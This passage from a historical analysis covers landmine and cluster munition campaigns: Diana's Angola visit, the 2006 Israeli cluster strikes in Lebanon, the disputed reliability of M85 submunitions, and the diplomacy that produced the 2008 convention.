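Millions of people saw pictures of a girl with one leg sitting on Diana's lap, while few outside medicine would have read Coupland and Korver's table of operations and blood transfusions. The pictures let the public see individual victims and gave editors a reason to report on a country they usually ignored. They also made it difficult for the government to stay silent. Ministers could leave an article in a medical journal unanswered, but the foreign secretary had to respond to Diana within a day, in public and in favour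 of a ban.

Diana reached this audience partly by leaving out what the surgeons had recorded. In June she declined to describe the injuries she had seen, because she had found that doing so turned too many people away. Her examples of victims were a grandmother gathering firewood and a child fetching water, and she hardly mentioned soldiers.

A visit also cannot show how common something is, so Diana relied on the campaign's numbers. Her figures of 800 deaths and 1,200 injuries a month were sound enough for the purpose, since they add up to the ICRC's estimate of 24,000 casualties a year. Some of her other numbers were less reliable. She said that one Angolan in 334 was an amputee, the highest rate in the world, but the estimate for Cambodia was one in 236. She put the number of mines in Angola at 17 million when she spoke in the minefield and 15 million in the speech, while the State Department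 listed 9 million. Rutherford quotes a Red Cross deminer who calculated that the high estimates would have required four jumbo jets full of mines a day for 20 years.

Her critics objected more to the proposed ban than to the figures. In his Spectator column *She should have called for more mine exports*, Anderson (1997) argued that a ban was irrelevant to Angola, where the mines were already in the ground. He wrote that she would have had a case if she had asked for more help with clearance, but that she had instead used the country as a "catwalk". According to The Independent's *The Ottawa Convention is a minefield in itself*, the reporter John Sweeney argued similarly in a television documentary on the first anniversary of her death.

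A ban does not remove mines already in the ground, as Diana said in June when she called for faster clearance. But Anderson treated clearance and a ban as competing aims, when clearance protects people who live beside old minefields and a ban is meant to prevent new ones. He also assumed that smart mines would reliably deactivate themselves, which Red Cross experts disputed.

Famous visitors can also distract from the cause. When Diana reached Sarajevo in August 1997, The Independent's *Victim's praise for Diana's message on landmines* (1997) reported on her campaign alongside world headlines about her new "romance". HALO planned for this when Prince Harry went to Angola in 2019. It sent journalists to other minefields and arranged interviews with survivors and female deminers to give the journalists more to report than the prince's visit.

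Harry also walked through Huambo, where the minefield his mother had visited is now a busy street with colleges, shops and a small furniture factory. More than a thousand other minefields in Angola still needed clearing. Heslop thinks the downside of Diana's legacy is that people believe the problem has been solved.

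## The submunitions left in southern Lebanon in 2006

Nine years after Diana's visit to Angola, a 34-day war between Israel and Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement, left unexploded submunitions across much of southern Lebanon. On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah fighters ambushed an Israeli border patrol, killed three soldiers and captured two. Israel responded with air strikes, a sea blockade and later a ground offensive, while Hezbollah fired 3,970 rockets at Israel.

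Southern Lebanon already contained unexploded submunitions from Israeli cluster bombs used in earlier decades. Borrie (2009) reports in *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the cluster munitions treaty, that clearance teams sometimes found them as much as a metre underground but considered them a minor problem compared with the region's landmines.

### The barrage before the ceasefire

Israel fired few cluster munitions in the first two weeks of the war. One early strike, on the village of Blida on 19 July, killed a woman in her home and wounded at least 12 people sheltering in a basement, seven of them children. Attacks increased in early August. The UN Security Council called for a ceasefire on 11 August, and it took effect at 8 a.m. on 14 August. UN officials estimated that in the 72 hours before the ceasefire, Israel fired 90 per cent of the cluster munitions it used in the war. Human Rights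 Watch's *The Impact of Israel's Use of Cluster Munitions in Lebanon* quotes a soldier who said his unit fired "all the munitions we had" without changing the direction of the gun.

The UN's estimate that 90 per cent of the submunitions were fired in the final barrage may be too high. A rocket commander told Human Rights Watch that one launcher had fired 360 rockets in a single day in early August, and that his unit later ran short of ammunition. Those rockets held 231,840 submunitions. If Israel fired four million in the whole war, the UN's estimate would mean that only 400,000 were fired before the final barrage, and that one launcher would account for more than half of them. But accounts from villagers and other soldiers, along with UN peacekeepers' records, all support a huge increase in the last days.

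Most of the submunitions came from artillery shells and American-designed M26 rockets, which hold 644 each. Israeli aircraft also dropped American cluster bombs, and researchers found casings stamped 1973 with a one-year warranty. Explosives deteriorate with age, so old submunitions fail more often. Firing at short range also produces more duds, and a reservist thought his unit had fired 20 to 25 per cent of its M26 rockets at 13 to 15 kilometres. Other submunitions failed to explode because soft farmland and trees cushioned their impact. Israeli instructors taught soldiers to expect 15 per cent of the M26's submunitions to fail, three times the manufacturer's figure.

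Hezbollah used cluster munitions on a much smaller scale. Its cluster rockets carried 35 Chinese-made submunitions each, and nobody knows how many it launched. Some of these submunitions landed in Lebanon when Israeli fire hit launchers and weapons stores and scattered their contents.

### The dispute over legality

In 2006 no treaty banned cluster munitions, so lawyers argued about the general rules of war. Those rules include distinction and also proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians outweighs the military advantage.

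Israel maintained that it had fired only at military targets, chiefly rocket launchers that Hezbollah had hidden in built-up areas and dense vegetation. It said that other weapons would have covered the launch areas less effectively and that most of the fire went into open ground. It also said its forces hit villages only in response to rockets fired from them, and after warning residents to leave. Dorit Tuval, an Israeli military lawyer, said the approaching ceasefire made no legal difference because the army was still in combat.

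Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* (2008) rejects this defence. Its researchers went to more than 40 towns and villages and found clear evidence of Hezbollah forces in only one. They argued that an unguided weapon with such a wide effect cannot target a launcher separately from the houses around it. Warnings did not help people who were too old, poor or frightened to leave, and commanders still had to take into account both these people and the families who would return to unexploded submunitions. An Israeli rocket commander told the newspaper Haaretz that his orders were to "flood" the area to make up for the rockets' inaccuracy.

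Human Rights Watch's case is strongest on whether Israel could foresee the duds. The army knew about them from earlier operations, trained its soldiers to expect failures and reportedly prohibited cluster fire on ground its own troops were about to enter. The evidence about what Israel was targeting is weaker, as Human Rights Watch partly concedes, because most potential witnesses had fled or were sheltering indoors, where they could easily have missed a nearby launcher.

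The UN's land data also give some support to Israel's claim about open ground. By January 2008, clearance teams had confirmed 38.7 square kilometres of contaminated land, of which about 4.3, or 11 per cent, was urban and 20 was farmland. These figures do not fit the account of Chris Clark, who ran the UN's mine-clearance centre in the south and said that "the vast majority of clusters were used in towns", although strikes on towns may have been denser. The figures also do not show that Israel kept a safe distance from houses.

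Israel could have answered many of these questions by naming the target of each strike, but it gave only general explanations. A first army inquiry found that troops had fired into populated areas against regulations. A second, in December 2007, cleared the army of breaking the law. Two UN inquiries concluded that the strikes were contrary to the principles of distinction and proportionality. Their findings are useful support for those of Human Rights Watch, which co-chaired the international campaign against cluster munitions and so had a position to defend.

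The law was also becoming clearer about casualties that occur after a war. In November 2006 CCW members, including Israel and the United States, recognised the foreseeable effects of explosive remnants as a factor in judging whether an attack is proportionate.

Hezbollah's conduct is easier to judge, because its rockets were too inaccurate to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and Borrie writes that it deliberately targeted civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon/Israel* (2026) reports that Hezbollah has since used cluster munitions again, unlawfully firing them into a town in northern Israel on 4 and 15 March 2026. The French version, *Liban/Israël : Le Hezbollah a utilisé des armes à sous-munitions* (2026), identifies the town as Metula and calls the attacks a possible war crime.

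### Mapping the strikes without firing data

The UN had a mine-clearance centre in the coastal city of Tyre because of the older minefields. Clark, a former British soldier, and his deputy Tekimiti Gilbert, a former New Zealand army engineer, stayed there through the war, preparing to clear ordinary bombs and shells, and perhaps new mines. On 15 August, Clark went inland to the town of Tibnin after a call about several casualties. Submunitions covered the road so thickly that an injured civilian could not get into the hospital, and Clark helped to clear the entrance. An Israeli cluster strike two days earlier had trapped about 375 people inside until a bulldozer opened a path.

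The centre's staff split into small teams, drove out with GPS devices and recorded the location of each submunition they saw. A night shift entered the coordinates into a computer map. The search teams used a method that clearance teams had developed in Kosovo, where NATO dropped cluster bombs in 1999. Searchers find the middle of a strike and work outwards until about 50 metres past the last sign of a submunition. In Lebanon the strikes overlapped, so it was often hard to tell where one ended. Evidence also disappeared as villagers and Hezbollah members carried duds away, sometimes in fruit boxes, and farmers paid Palestinian labourers to do the same.

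With Israeli firing data, the teams would have known where to look. Despite repeated requests, by late 2008 the Tyre office had received only one hand-drawn map showing little more than firing angles. Israel handed over technical data and maps in May 2009. By then the UN had found most of the sites itself. It had found 10 in the first two days after the ceasefire and 962 by January 2008.

Counting sites did not show how many submunitions Israel had fired, so the UN centre estimated the number. It took a press report of 160,000 artillery shells, assumed that 10 to 20 per cent were cluster shells with 88 submunitions each, and added the submunitions from the 1,800 rockets that Israeli soldiers had mentioned to Haaretz. Reservists told Human Rights Watch that a second battalion had fired another 1,000 rockets, which accounts for the difference between the two totals.

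| Source of submunitions | Calculation | Submunitions |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells | 16,000 to 32,000 × 88 | 1.4 to 2.8 million |
| Rockets, reserve battalion | 1,800 × 644 | 1.2 million |
| UN total | | 2.6 to 4.0 million |
| Rockets, active-duty battalion | 1,000 × 644 | 0.6 million |
| Human Rights Watch total | | 3.2 to 4.6 million |

Nobody had measured what share of the shells were cluster shells, and doubling the assumed share adds 1.4 million submunitions to the total. Both totals leave out bombs dropped by aircraft, whose number was unknown. Even the lower total exceeds the roughly 1.9 million submunitions that the United States and its allies used in Iraq in 2003, and Israel fired its submunitions into a much smaller area.

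### How many failed to explode

The number of duds was harder still to estimate. In October 2006 Justin Brady, a UN planning officer, told Rizvi (2006), in *HEALTH*, a news report, that there could be up to one million and that there were "certainly in hundreds of thousands". One million duds among four million submunitions would be a failure rate of 25 per cent:

1,000,000 / 4,000,000 = 25%

Clark's centre projected the same average rate, but this does not confirm the estimate of a million duds, because the UN had used high failure rates to reach it. Applying the same rate to the UN's lower total gives 650,000 duds. Israel put the rate below 10 per cent, which would mean fewer than 260,000 duds using the UN's lower total, or fewer than 400,000 using its higher one.

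Clearance records give a rough minimum. Teams had destroyed more than 144,000 submunitions by mid-April 2007, and in late 2008 UN experts suspected that as many as 50,000 were left in the areas that most needed clearing:

(144,000 + 50,000) / 4,000,000 ≈ 5%

With the lower total of 2.6 million submunitions, the rate is 7.5 per cent. The true rate was probably higher, because this calculation leaves out the duds that teams destroyed between April 2007 and late 2008, those that residents removed, and those that the Lebanese army cleared without keeping detailed records. But for the total to reach a million, the calculation would have to have missed more than four times as many duds as the 194,000 it included. A million was therefore probably too high, although Brady's "hundreds of thousands" is plausible.

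Failure rates at single sites can mislead too. Clearance staff reported a rate of nearly 70 per cent in Tibnin, but people are most likely to report places where they see many duds, so early findings may have overstated the average. The rate also varied between weapons, and even the Israeli M85, a submunition with a self-destruct device, failed far more often than tests had suggested.

### Who was killed and injured

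Submunitions killed or injured 57 people in the first month after the ceasefire. An early UN count recorded 45 civilian casualties in the first week, as families came back to damaged houses and began clearing rubble. From October to December, the monthly figure was in the high teens. By the end of September 2008, the UN had recorded 261 civilian casualties from all unexploded weapons. Submunitions caused 215 of these, including 20 deaths.

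Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Harm*, another chapter of its 2008 report, describes many of these accidents. Musa Hattab came home to Habboush on the morning of the ceasefire and picked up a submunition beside his house, which killed him and his 13-year-old nephew. In Sawane a submunition fell from a tree in an area a team had already cleared, killing a 16-year-old and injuring five of his brothers and cousins. About a third of the 192 casualties the UN had listed by January 2008 were under 18. Several children said they had mistaken a submunition for a drink can or, in one case, a perfume bottle.

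Naharnet's *Child dies of wounds from Israeli cluster bomb explosion in Haboush* (2026) reports that an explosive left behind in Habboush killed a boy. Although the title mentions a cluster bomb, the text mentions only unexploded Israeli ordnance of unstated age, so the death may be unrelated to the 2006 strikes.

Some early casualty figures were too high, or included people other than civilian victims of submunitions. In October 2006 Rizvi reported that Landmine Action, a British campaign group, had found that cluster munitions were killing or maiming three or four people a day. That rate would have produced at least 195 casualties by the middle of October, almost as many as the UN recorded in two years. The UN's figures for the first month average fewer than two a day.

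Sources disagree about how many clearance workers died. Borrie counts 14 killed and 41 injured by the end of September 2008, mostly by submunitions. Human Rights Watch counts 17 killed and 25 injured by January of that year, but the summary of the same report gives a total of 29 casualties. On either death toll, the work was very dangerous, since submunitions killed only 20 civilians over the whole period.

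### What the contamination cost

The war ended just before the autumn harvest in a region where about 70 per cent of household income came from farming. Olive trees there tend to bear heavily every other year, and a heavy crop was expected in 2006. Farmers could not safely irrigate because unexploded submunitions would sink into the wet soil. In Yohmor, researchers watched people picking olives with dozens of submunitions lying around the trunks and ladders.

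A UN commission of inquiry called the strikes "a de facto scattering of anti-personnel mines". Borrie disagrees with the comparison, because a mine reliably explodes when someone steps on it, whereas a dud is unpredictable. He saw a live submunition in a wheat field that, he was told, a farmer had ploughed at least a dozen times since the war. This unpredictability may tempt people to take risks, because a farmer who has worked around duds for weeks without an accident has some reason to think he can finish the harvest safely, even though he could still set one off.

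Landmine Action put the economic cost of the submunitions at between US$153.8 million and US$233.2 million. This includes lost farm production, clearance, safety education, and the economic cost of deaths and injuries, but not the Lebanese government's spending on clearance by its army. By May 2008, donors had paid about $120 million for clearance and safety work, at least half of the total and four times the cost of the response in Kosovo. Lost production was a small part of the total, at about $25 million, but it came to around $8,000 for each of 3,105 landowners in a country where annual output per person was $5,300.

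### Why a small toll drew so much attention

The ICRC had estimated that mines killed or injured 24,000 people a year in the 1990s, a rate that would produce 215 casualties in less than four days. Yet governments that had discussed cluster munitions for years without much urgency now had to respond to events in Lebanon.

Evidence from Lebanon arrived faster than the evidence on landmines had. Red Cross surgeons had spent years collecting records before they could compare mines with other weapons. In Lebanon, journalists were already covering the war when the first families returned home, and Human Rights Watch, which had researchers in the country throughout, reported the strike on Blida five days after it happened.

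The duds were also easy to see and photograph. By the minimum estimate of 194,000, they averaged about one for every 200 square metres of contaminated land, an area smaller than a tennis court. They lay in kitchens and gardens and hung from fruit trees. The danger was easy to understand, and it was hard to argue that the victims had wandered onto a battlefield.

The timing made the strikes look worse. David Shearer, the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Lebanon, said it "defied belief" that Israel had fired so many cluster munitions after the Security Council had called for a ceasefire. A New York Times editorial pointed out on 26 August that many of the duds were American-made, so the story also concerned American readers.

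Clark and his staff were UN witnesses who had handled the submunitions and mapped the strikes, and governments could not dismiss them as campaigners. Their office was in Tyre only because southern Lebanon already had mines. A similar barrage in a country without such an office might have taken much longer to document.

Jan Egeland, the UN's emergency relief coordinator, brought these reports to a wider audience. On 30 August he called Israel's use of cluster munitions "shocking and completely immoral". On 7 November, as the CCW review conference opened in Geneva, he called for a worldwide freeze on their use until states had agreed on effective law. Borrie describes such a public call from someone in Egeland's position as unprecedented, although Brady told Rizvi that UN agencies had already called for a freeze in 2003.

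## How Lebanon undercut the technical fix and sped up the Oslo process

Before the 2006 war, most governments that worried about cluster munitions wanted to improve them, not ban them. In November 2003 the Dutch foreign minister, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, opened the founding meeting of the Cluster Munition Coalition, the international campaign, and said that "the world needs better cluster bombs". Norway told the CCW in July 2004 that it would accept a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent, in any climate and on any ground. In March 2005 Britain promised that by 2015 all its submunitions would have a self-destruct device and a failure rate below 1 per cent.

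Campaigners called this approach the technical fix, and some of them partly accepted it. Borrie reports that Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada wanted to target the "worst culprits" first, and that the coalition set up a working group to list them. Rae McGrath, the founder of the Mines Advisory Group, disagreed. In October 2004 he argued to colleagues that nobody had shown self-destruct devices would greatly reduce the danger, and that a cluster munition with no duds would still hit everyone in a wide area.

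### The best available bomblet

Supporters of the technical fix could point to the M85, which an Israeli company had designed to correct the high failure rates of older American submunitions. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern 2007), a study of the weapon's reliability, describes the two ways it can explode. An artillery shell carries 49 of these bomblets and releases them a few hundred metres above the target. The shell's spin throws a locking pin outwards in each bomblet. A ribbon unfurls in the air and unscrews the striker, and a slide then moves the detonator into line beneath it. When the bomblet lands, the striker should hit the detonator. The slide's movement also lights a slow-burning fuse, which should set off the same detonator 15 seconds later if the impact has not.

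The second system can therefore fail for the same reasons as the first. If a neighbouring bomblet dents the casing on the way out of the shell and the slide jams, neither system can work. A faulty detonator also disables both.

Britain fired 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003. Its commanders assumed that 0.74 per cent would fail, leaving about 760 duds. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there, remembered finding two to four duds per shell, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in all. But this was one man's recollection, and clearance teams had not kept systematic records, so governments could go on quoting the lower figure.

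### What Britain had not measured

British ministers said they had struck the right balance between military need and the risk to civilians. Brian Rappert of the University of Exeter looked for the information they had used to judge that risk. *Out of Balance* (Rappert, 2005) analysed more than 900 entries on cluster munitions in the parliamentary record since 1990, a period during which Britain fought in the Gulf, Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and Iraq.

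He found that the government had made no practical assessment of the harm. In April 2003 the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, told the Commons he was confident of the balance. Three months later the Labour MP Joan Ruddock asked what reviews the ministry had done of civilian casualties from unexploded submunitions in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan. Adam Ingram, the armed forces minister, replied that it had done none. Officials nevertheless dismissed other people's casualty figures as unproven and repeated the manufacturers' claims about reliability.

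Rappert concluded that Britain had been judging proportionality with almost no evidence about the harm to civilians, and had given the military the benefit of the doubt. His report was a campaign document that Landmine Action published with a grant from Diana's memorial fund. Parliamentary answers also cannot show everything officials knew. But Ingram's reply was the government's own admission, and it is hard to read any other way. The Independent gave the report its whole front page, but British diplomats at the CCW avoided discussing it.

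Landmine Action then used the Freedom of Information Act to ask how reliable Britain's M85s were. In March 2006 the defence ministry disclosed that 2.3 per cent had failed in a test the previous autumn, more than twice the rate Britain had promised. The ministry combined this result with the 0.74 per cent from earlier acceptance tests to get an overall rate of 1.9 per cent, still above the promised rate. British gunners had carried out the test at Hjerkinn, a firing range in the Norwegian mountains. Norway's own M85s had recently failed at a rate of 2.04 per cent.

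### Norway tests its own shells

Norway's own arsenal was making its position on cluster weapons awkward. In June 2005 the ethics council of its state oil fund recommended selling the fund's holdings in companies that made key parts for these weapons, and the government agreed. In October a new coalition promised to work for an international ban on "cluster bombs". Yet the army owned 53,000 artillery shells filled with submunitions, about 40 per cent of its artillery ammunition. It called them "cargo ammunition" and insisted they were different. Tormod Strand, a television journalist, and Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid established that they were cluster munitions and that one type contained M85s under a German name.

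On 13 June 2006, a month before the war in Lebanon, Norway's defence minister suspended use of the shells until the army had tested them again. Before the tests, Richard Moyes of Landmine Action asked the Norwegians why the limit on the failure rate was 1 per cent and not 2, and why they thought a test could predict failures in a war. He suspected that armies and manufacturers had chosen 1 per cent because it was the lowest rate they could hope to achieve on a test range.

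The tests began on 18 September. Gunners fired 192 shells with M85s from 17 and 21 kilometres away onto a field of sand and gravel, where sensors recorded the time and position of every explosion. Conditions were so controlled that the army stopped for a day because the wind was too noisy for the microphones. The shells released 9,408 bomblets, of which 104 failed:

192 × 49 = 9,408

104 / 9,408 ≈ 1.11%

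This was just above the limit, but the test was too small to show that the true rate was. If exactly 1 per cent of M85s fail in the long run, a test of this size will leave 94 duds on average, and the number will vary by chance. The standard deviation, a measure of that variation, is about 10:

√(9,408 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 9.7

Bomblets that exactly met the limit would produce at least as many duds as Norway's 104 about one time in six. The result is consistent with any true rate from roughly 0.9 to 1.3 per cent. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each failure as independent, whereas bomblets from the same shell share spin and handling.

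Even a slightly better result would not have proved that the shells met the limit. Few armies test as many as 10,000 bomblets. King and colleagues calculated that an army that did could claim a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence only if no more than 83 failed.

The results for the two propellant charges are more informative than the average.

| Propellant charge | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
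|---|---|---|---|
| Four modules | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Five modules | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Total | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |

A stronger charge makes the shell spin faster, which puts more strain on the bomblets as they leave it. With five modules, a true rate of 1 per cent would have produced about 31 duds, with only about a one in a hundred chance of 46 or more. The shells therefore probably did exceed the limit with the stronger charge. The published average would have been about 1.3 per cent if gunners had fired two-thirds of the shells with five modules instead of one-third. Britain and Israel had guns with longer barrels that could take a sixth module.

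The test also provided little evidence about the self-destruct device, the feature on which the technical fix depended. On hard gravel nearly every bomblet that armed exploded on impact, and the device caused only 26 of the 9,304 explosions. Of the 104 duds, 95 had never armed, so the device could not have worked on them. The other nine had armed, and on those it failed. The test therefore tried the device only 35 times, and it worked 26 times, or 74 per cent. Without it there would have been 130 duds and a failure rate of 1.38 per cent. On soft soil or among trees, more bomblets survive the impact, so far more would have depended on the device.

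### Dullum's visit to Lebanon

In late October 2006 Ove Dullum, a physicist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, accepted an invitation from Norwegian People's Aid to look at the M85s in southern Lebanon. On the first day he argued with Chris Clark of the UN clearance office, telling him that thorough testing had put the failure rate at about 1 per cent. After they visited the strike sites, Dullum had to admit that Clark was right. He came to think that between 5 and 10 per cent of the M85s had failed.

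Percentages this small can obscure how much the estimates differ. For every 100,000 bomblets fired, they imply the following numbers of duds:

| Basis | Failure rate | Duds per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| British commanders' assumption, Iraq 2003 | 0.74% | 740 |
| Norway's limit | 1% | 1,000 |
| Norwegian test, 2006 | 1.11% | 1,110 |
| British test, 2005 | 2.3% | 2,300 |
| Dullum's estimate, Lebanon 2006 | 5–10% | 5,000–10,000 |

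Norway had missed its limit by 110 duds per 100,000. Dullum's estimate exceeded the Norwegian test result by at least 3,890.

Dullum then worked with Østern and Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, on the 2007 study. They confirmed 19 places where Israel had fired M85s and examined six of them closely. At four of these, a specially trained team searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil. The researchers worked out how many bomblets had fallen by counting the empty shells and base parts nearby and multiplying by 49.

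They could calculate a rate at three sites. One had 19 duds from at most four shells, another had 17 from three, and the third had six from a single shell. They give the rates as at least 9.6 per cent, 11.5 per cent and 12.2 per cent. Taken together:

(19 + 17 + 6) / (196 + 147 + 49) = 42 / 392 ≈ 10.7%

Eight shells are a much smaller sample than Norway's 192, but they are enough to rule out a dud rate near 1 per cent, which would have produced about four duds instead of the 42 at these sites.

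A more serious weakness is how the researchers found the sites. The UN and clearance teams had reported them because they contained duds, so a strike in which every bomblet exploded would not have been listed. King and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They also mention a site at Kfar Seer where the Mines Advisory Group estimated a dud rate of only 1.5 to 3 per cent after an initial visit, although it expected a full search to find more duds.

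The selection may have raised the average, but it can hardly explain the whole gap. If each M85 had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. Dullum's range of 5 to 10 per cent is a safer estimate for Lebanon as a whole than the study's "around 10%", but is still several times the test result.

The researchers also left out shells that had opened too low or hit the ground unopened. At the third site, three such shells left 43 duds, and including them would have raised the dud rate there from 12 to 25 per cent. Leaving them out makes sense for judging the bomblet, but those 43 duds are as dangerous to a farmer as the rest.

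The Israeli and Norwegian bomblets also differed somewhat. The Israeli ones dated from 1990 and were six or seven years older, and nobody outside the Israeli army knew which charges its gunners had used. Greater age or stronger charges could have raised the failure rate, though according to the study, age probably mattered little in well-kept ammunition. But armies use older stock and stronger charges in wars, and a treaty limit based on tests would have had to allow for that. Conditions in Lebanon were otherwise fairly good for the M85, with trained crews, mild weather and mostly hard ground at the sites studied.

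Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study, and Norwegian People's Aid was campaigning for a ban. These are reasons to be cautious about the study, but Dullum had gone to Lebanon expecting the opposite of what it found.

Defenders of the M85 also argued for counting only "hazardous" duds, meaning those that had armed. The manufacturer claimed a rate of 0.06 per cent on this basis, and in May 2007 Germany proposed a CCW protocol with a limit of 1 per cent for "dangerous" duds. In the Norwegian test, only about one dud in ten had armed, and at that ratio a weapon could meet the German limit while leaving nearly 10 per cent of its bomblets unexploded.

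Norwegian scientists tested whether unarmed duds were safe by putting 133 of them, of two types, in cement mixers for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling. They expected none to explode, but 32 did, including 18 of the 93 M85s. And in Lebanon, about half the M85 duds from shells that had opened normally were armed.

### From moratorium to treaty

The Norwegian government acted before it had Dullum's findings. On 24 October Jonas Gahr Støre, the foreign minister, told parliament that Lebanon had shown the need for stronger law and that Norway would take the lead on a ban. On 3 November, Dullum's last day in the field, Støre and the defence minister extended the moratorium until states agreed on an international prohibition. Borrie thinks the war cut short what might have been a long argument about a few tenths of a per cent, and that the test and Dullum's visit confirmed a decision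 ministers had already taken.

Four days later the CCW review conference opened in Geneva. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden had proposed negotiating a binding agreement on cluster munitions. Norway supported the aim but did not co-sponsor the proposal, because it did not want to commit to the CCW. Britain prepared a rival text with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. That text proposed another round of expert talks on existing law and the weapons' reliability, and the conference adopted it under the consensus rule.

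Sweden meanwhile gathered 25 states behind a declaration calling for an agreement on cluster munitions. The declaration proposed to ban only those that posed serious humanitarian hazards, "for example" because they were unreliable or inaccurate. Three months after the ceasefire, many of the governments most critical of cluster munitions still distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable types.

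On the conference's second-to-last day, Støre announced that Norway would host a meeting to start work on a ban. The American delegation said it was disappointed, and the head of the British delegation later recalled that Norway's move felt like having "the rug pulled from beneath us". Norway still wanted Britain to come, because other NATO members would find it easier to attend if a close American ally was there. Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, accepted in January 2007. Her letter stressed, with underlining by hand, that Britain did *not* want a *parallel* track to the CCW.

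At the Oslo conference in February, 46 states endorsed a declaration promising to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Governments could all accept this phrase while disagreeing about which weapons it covered. Norwegian People's Aid could read it as covering every cluster munition, whereas Britain circulated a draft that would have banned only those whose submunitions lacked a fail-safe mechanism, so armies could have kept the M85.

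The campaign had the same disagreement. At a planning meeting in January, Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada had preferred to call for a ban on inaccurate and unreliable cluster munitions, because they thought more states would support it. Moyes and Thomas Nash, the coalition's coordinator, feared that dividing the weapons into categories would bring back the technical arguments that had occupied the CCW for years.

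### How the definition shifted the burden of proof

If a treaty bans only unreliable cluster munitions, someone has to prove that a particular weapon is unreliable. The army that owns it chooses the ground, the charge and the number of shells for the test, and may keep the results secret. Critics have to wait for a war and then count the duds left in people's fields, after the weapon has already done the harm the treaty was meant to prevent.

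The text that states adopted in Dublin in May 2008 starts from the opposite presumption. A state that wants to keep a weapon with explosive submunitions must show that it meets every condition of the exemption for anti-armour weapons. The conditions describe the design of the weapon, and none of them is a failure rate. The M85 does not come close to meeting them:

| Condition for exemption | M85 in its artillery shell |
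|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 49 |
| Each heavier than 4 kilograms | 0.29 kilograms |
| Each detects and attacks a single target | Scatters up to 100 metres from the centre |
| Electronic self-destruct | Slow-burning fuse |
| Electronic self-deactivation | None |

Officials can check most of these criteria against a technical drawing, without test-firing 10,000 bomblets. Dullum had thought of using weight as a criterion nearly a year before Dublin, during long discussions with Østern about how a ban might work. The rest of the exemption resembled earlier national rules. Norway's oil fund had exempted makers of weapons with no more than ten target-seeking submunitions, and in May 2006 Belgium had excluded certain anti-armour weapons from its ban. The convention affected self-destruct weapons in France, which withdrew an artillery shell with 63 self-destructing submunitions from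 service in connection with signing.

Campaigners had begun to shift the burden of proof to governments before there was a draft treaty. Rappert asked what evidence the British government had for saying that the number of civilians killed by its submunitions was acceptable, instead of trying to prove that number himself. He found that the government had none. The M85 findings then discredited governments' main technical evidence, their test results, which made promises that the next device would work better much less convincing.

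But states did not apply this principle consistently. They exempted the advanced anti-armour weapons because of their design, without combat evidence that few of them fail. Testing them to the standard that King and colleagues describe would be prohibitively expensive. The small number of submunitions in each weapon does limit the risk. At a 10 per cent failure rate, a shell with nine submunitions would leave about one dud on average, compared with about five from an M85 shell.

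### Whether the treaty needed the war

Much of what led to the treaty happened before the fighting began in July 2006. Norway's coalition had made its promise in October 2005, and its moratorium followed in June 2006. In Belgium, campaigners had collected more than 200,000 signatures and defeated an arms industry request to exempt weapons with few submunitions and a failure rate below 1 per cent. In 2005 Nash and Moyes had published a report on earlier cluster strikes in Lebanon that suggested negotiating a ban outside the CCW. Diplomats and campaigners met in Geneva and London in March 2006 to discuss what to do if the CCW's review failed, as many of them expected.

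Borrie quotes Virgil Wiebe, an American legal academic, who called the war "necessary but not sufficient" for the Oslo process. Cluster munitions had also caused outrage after Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002 and Iraq in 2003, but no ban followed. By 2006, however, there was a government with money, experience of the Ottawa process and a public promise to keep. In Kingdon's terms, the politics and a proposal were nearly ready when the problem became impossible to ignore.

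It is harder to say whether the war was necessary for the ban. The best evidence that it was comes from governments that changed their minds. After New Zealand's disposal troops reported from Lebanon to Phil Goff, the minister for both defence and disarmament, he concluded that cluster munitions should be illegal. In September Clark travelled from Tyre to show CCW delegates photographs of submunitions in homes and trees. Some of their governments had been content with better reliability and a ban on use in populated areas, but after his talk they began to doubt that this would be enough.

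The number of supporters also rose quickly, from six states behind the proposal for negotiations in September to 25 behind Sweden's declaration in November and 46 at Oslo in February. But each group endorsed something different, and the Oslo wording was vague enough for Britain to accept. The war also left some governments unmoved. The European Union's joint statement to the CCW, only weeks after the ceasefire, did not mention Lebanon. The largest users and owners of cluster munitions opposed negotiations as strongly in November as they had in the spring.

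Norway would probably have started some kind of process even without the war, because it had committed itself publicly and the CCW was likely to disappoint it. The war brought the process forward and increased support for it.

The war in Lebanon may have mattered more for what the treaty banned. Before the war, several governments were limiting their stocks to weapons that met a reliability standard. In June 2006 Germany stopped buying new cluster munitions and gave up two types because more than 1 per cent of their submunitions became "dangerous" duds. Norway's shells exceeded its limit by only ten duds out of 9,408 submunitions, and the army might have met the limit on paper by giving up the stronger propellant charge. A treaty based on reliability limits could well have allowed the M85 submunition.

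Belgium is the main evidence against this view. In June 2005 its defence ministry asked for an exception for submunitions with self-destruct devices, and the senate refused. Belgian politicians had rejected the technical fix a year before anyone counted M85 duds in Lebanon. But Belgian diplomats seemed embarrassed by their country's law at the CCW meeting in March 2006 and did not try to persuade other governments to copy it.

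## Why the evidence did not persuade or hold every state

A government deciding whether to give up mines has to judge how likely an invasion is and how many lives mines would save if one came. If it expects an attack, it can accept all the casualty figures from the Red Cross hospitals and still keep its mines.

Most governments that stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty or later left it reasoned in roughly this way. They seldom disputed the number of victims.

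### The American case for mines in Korea

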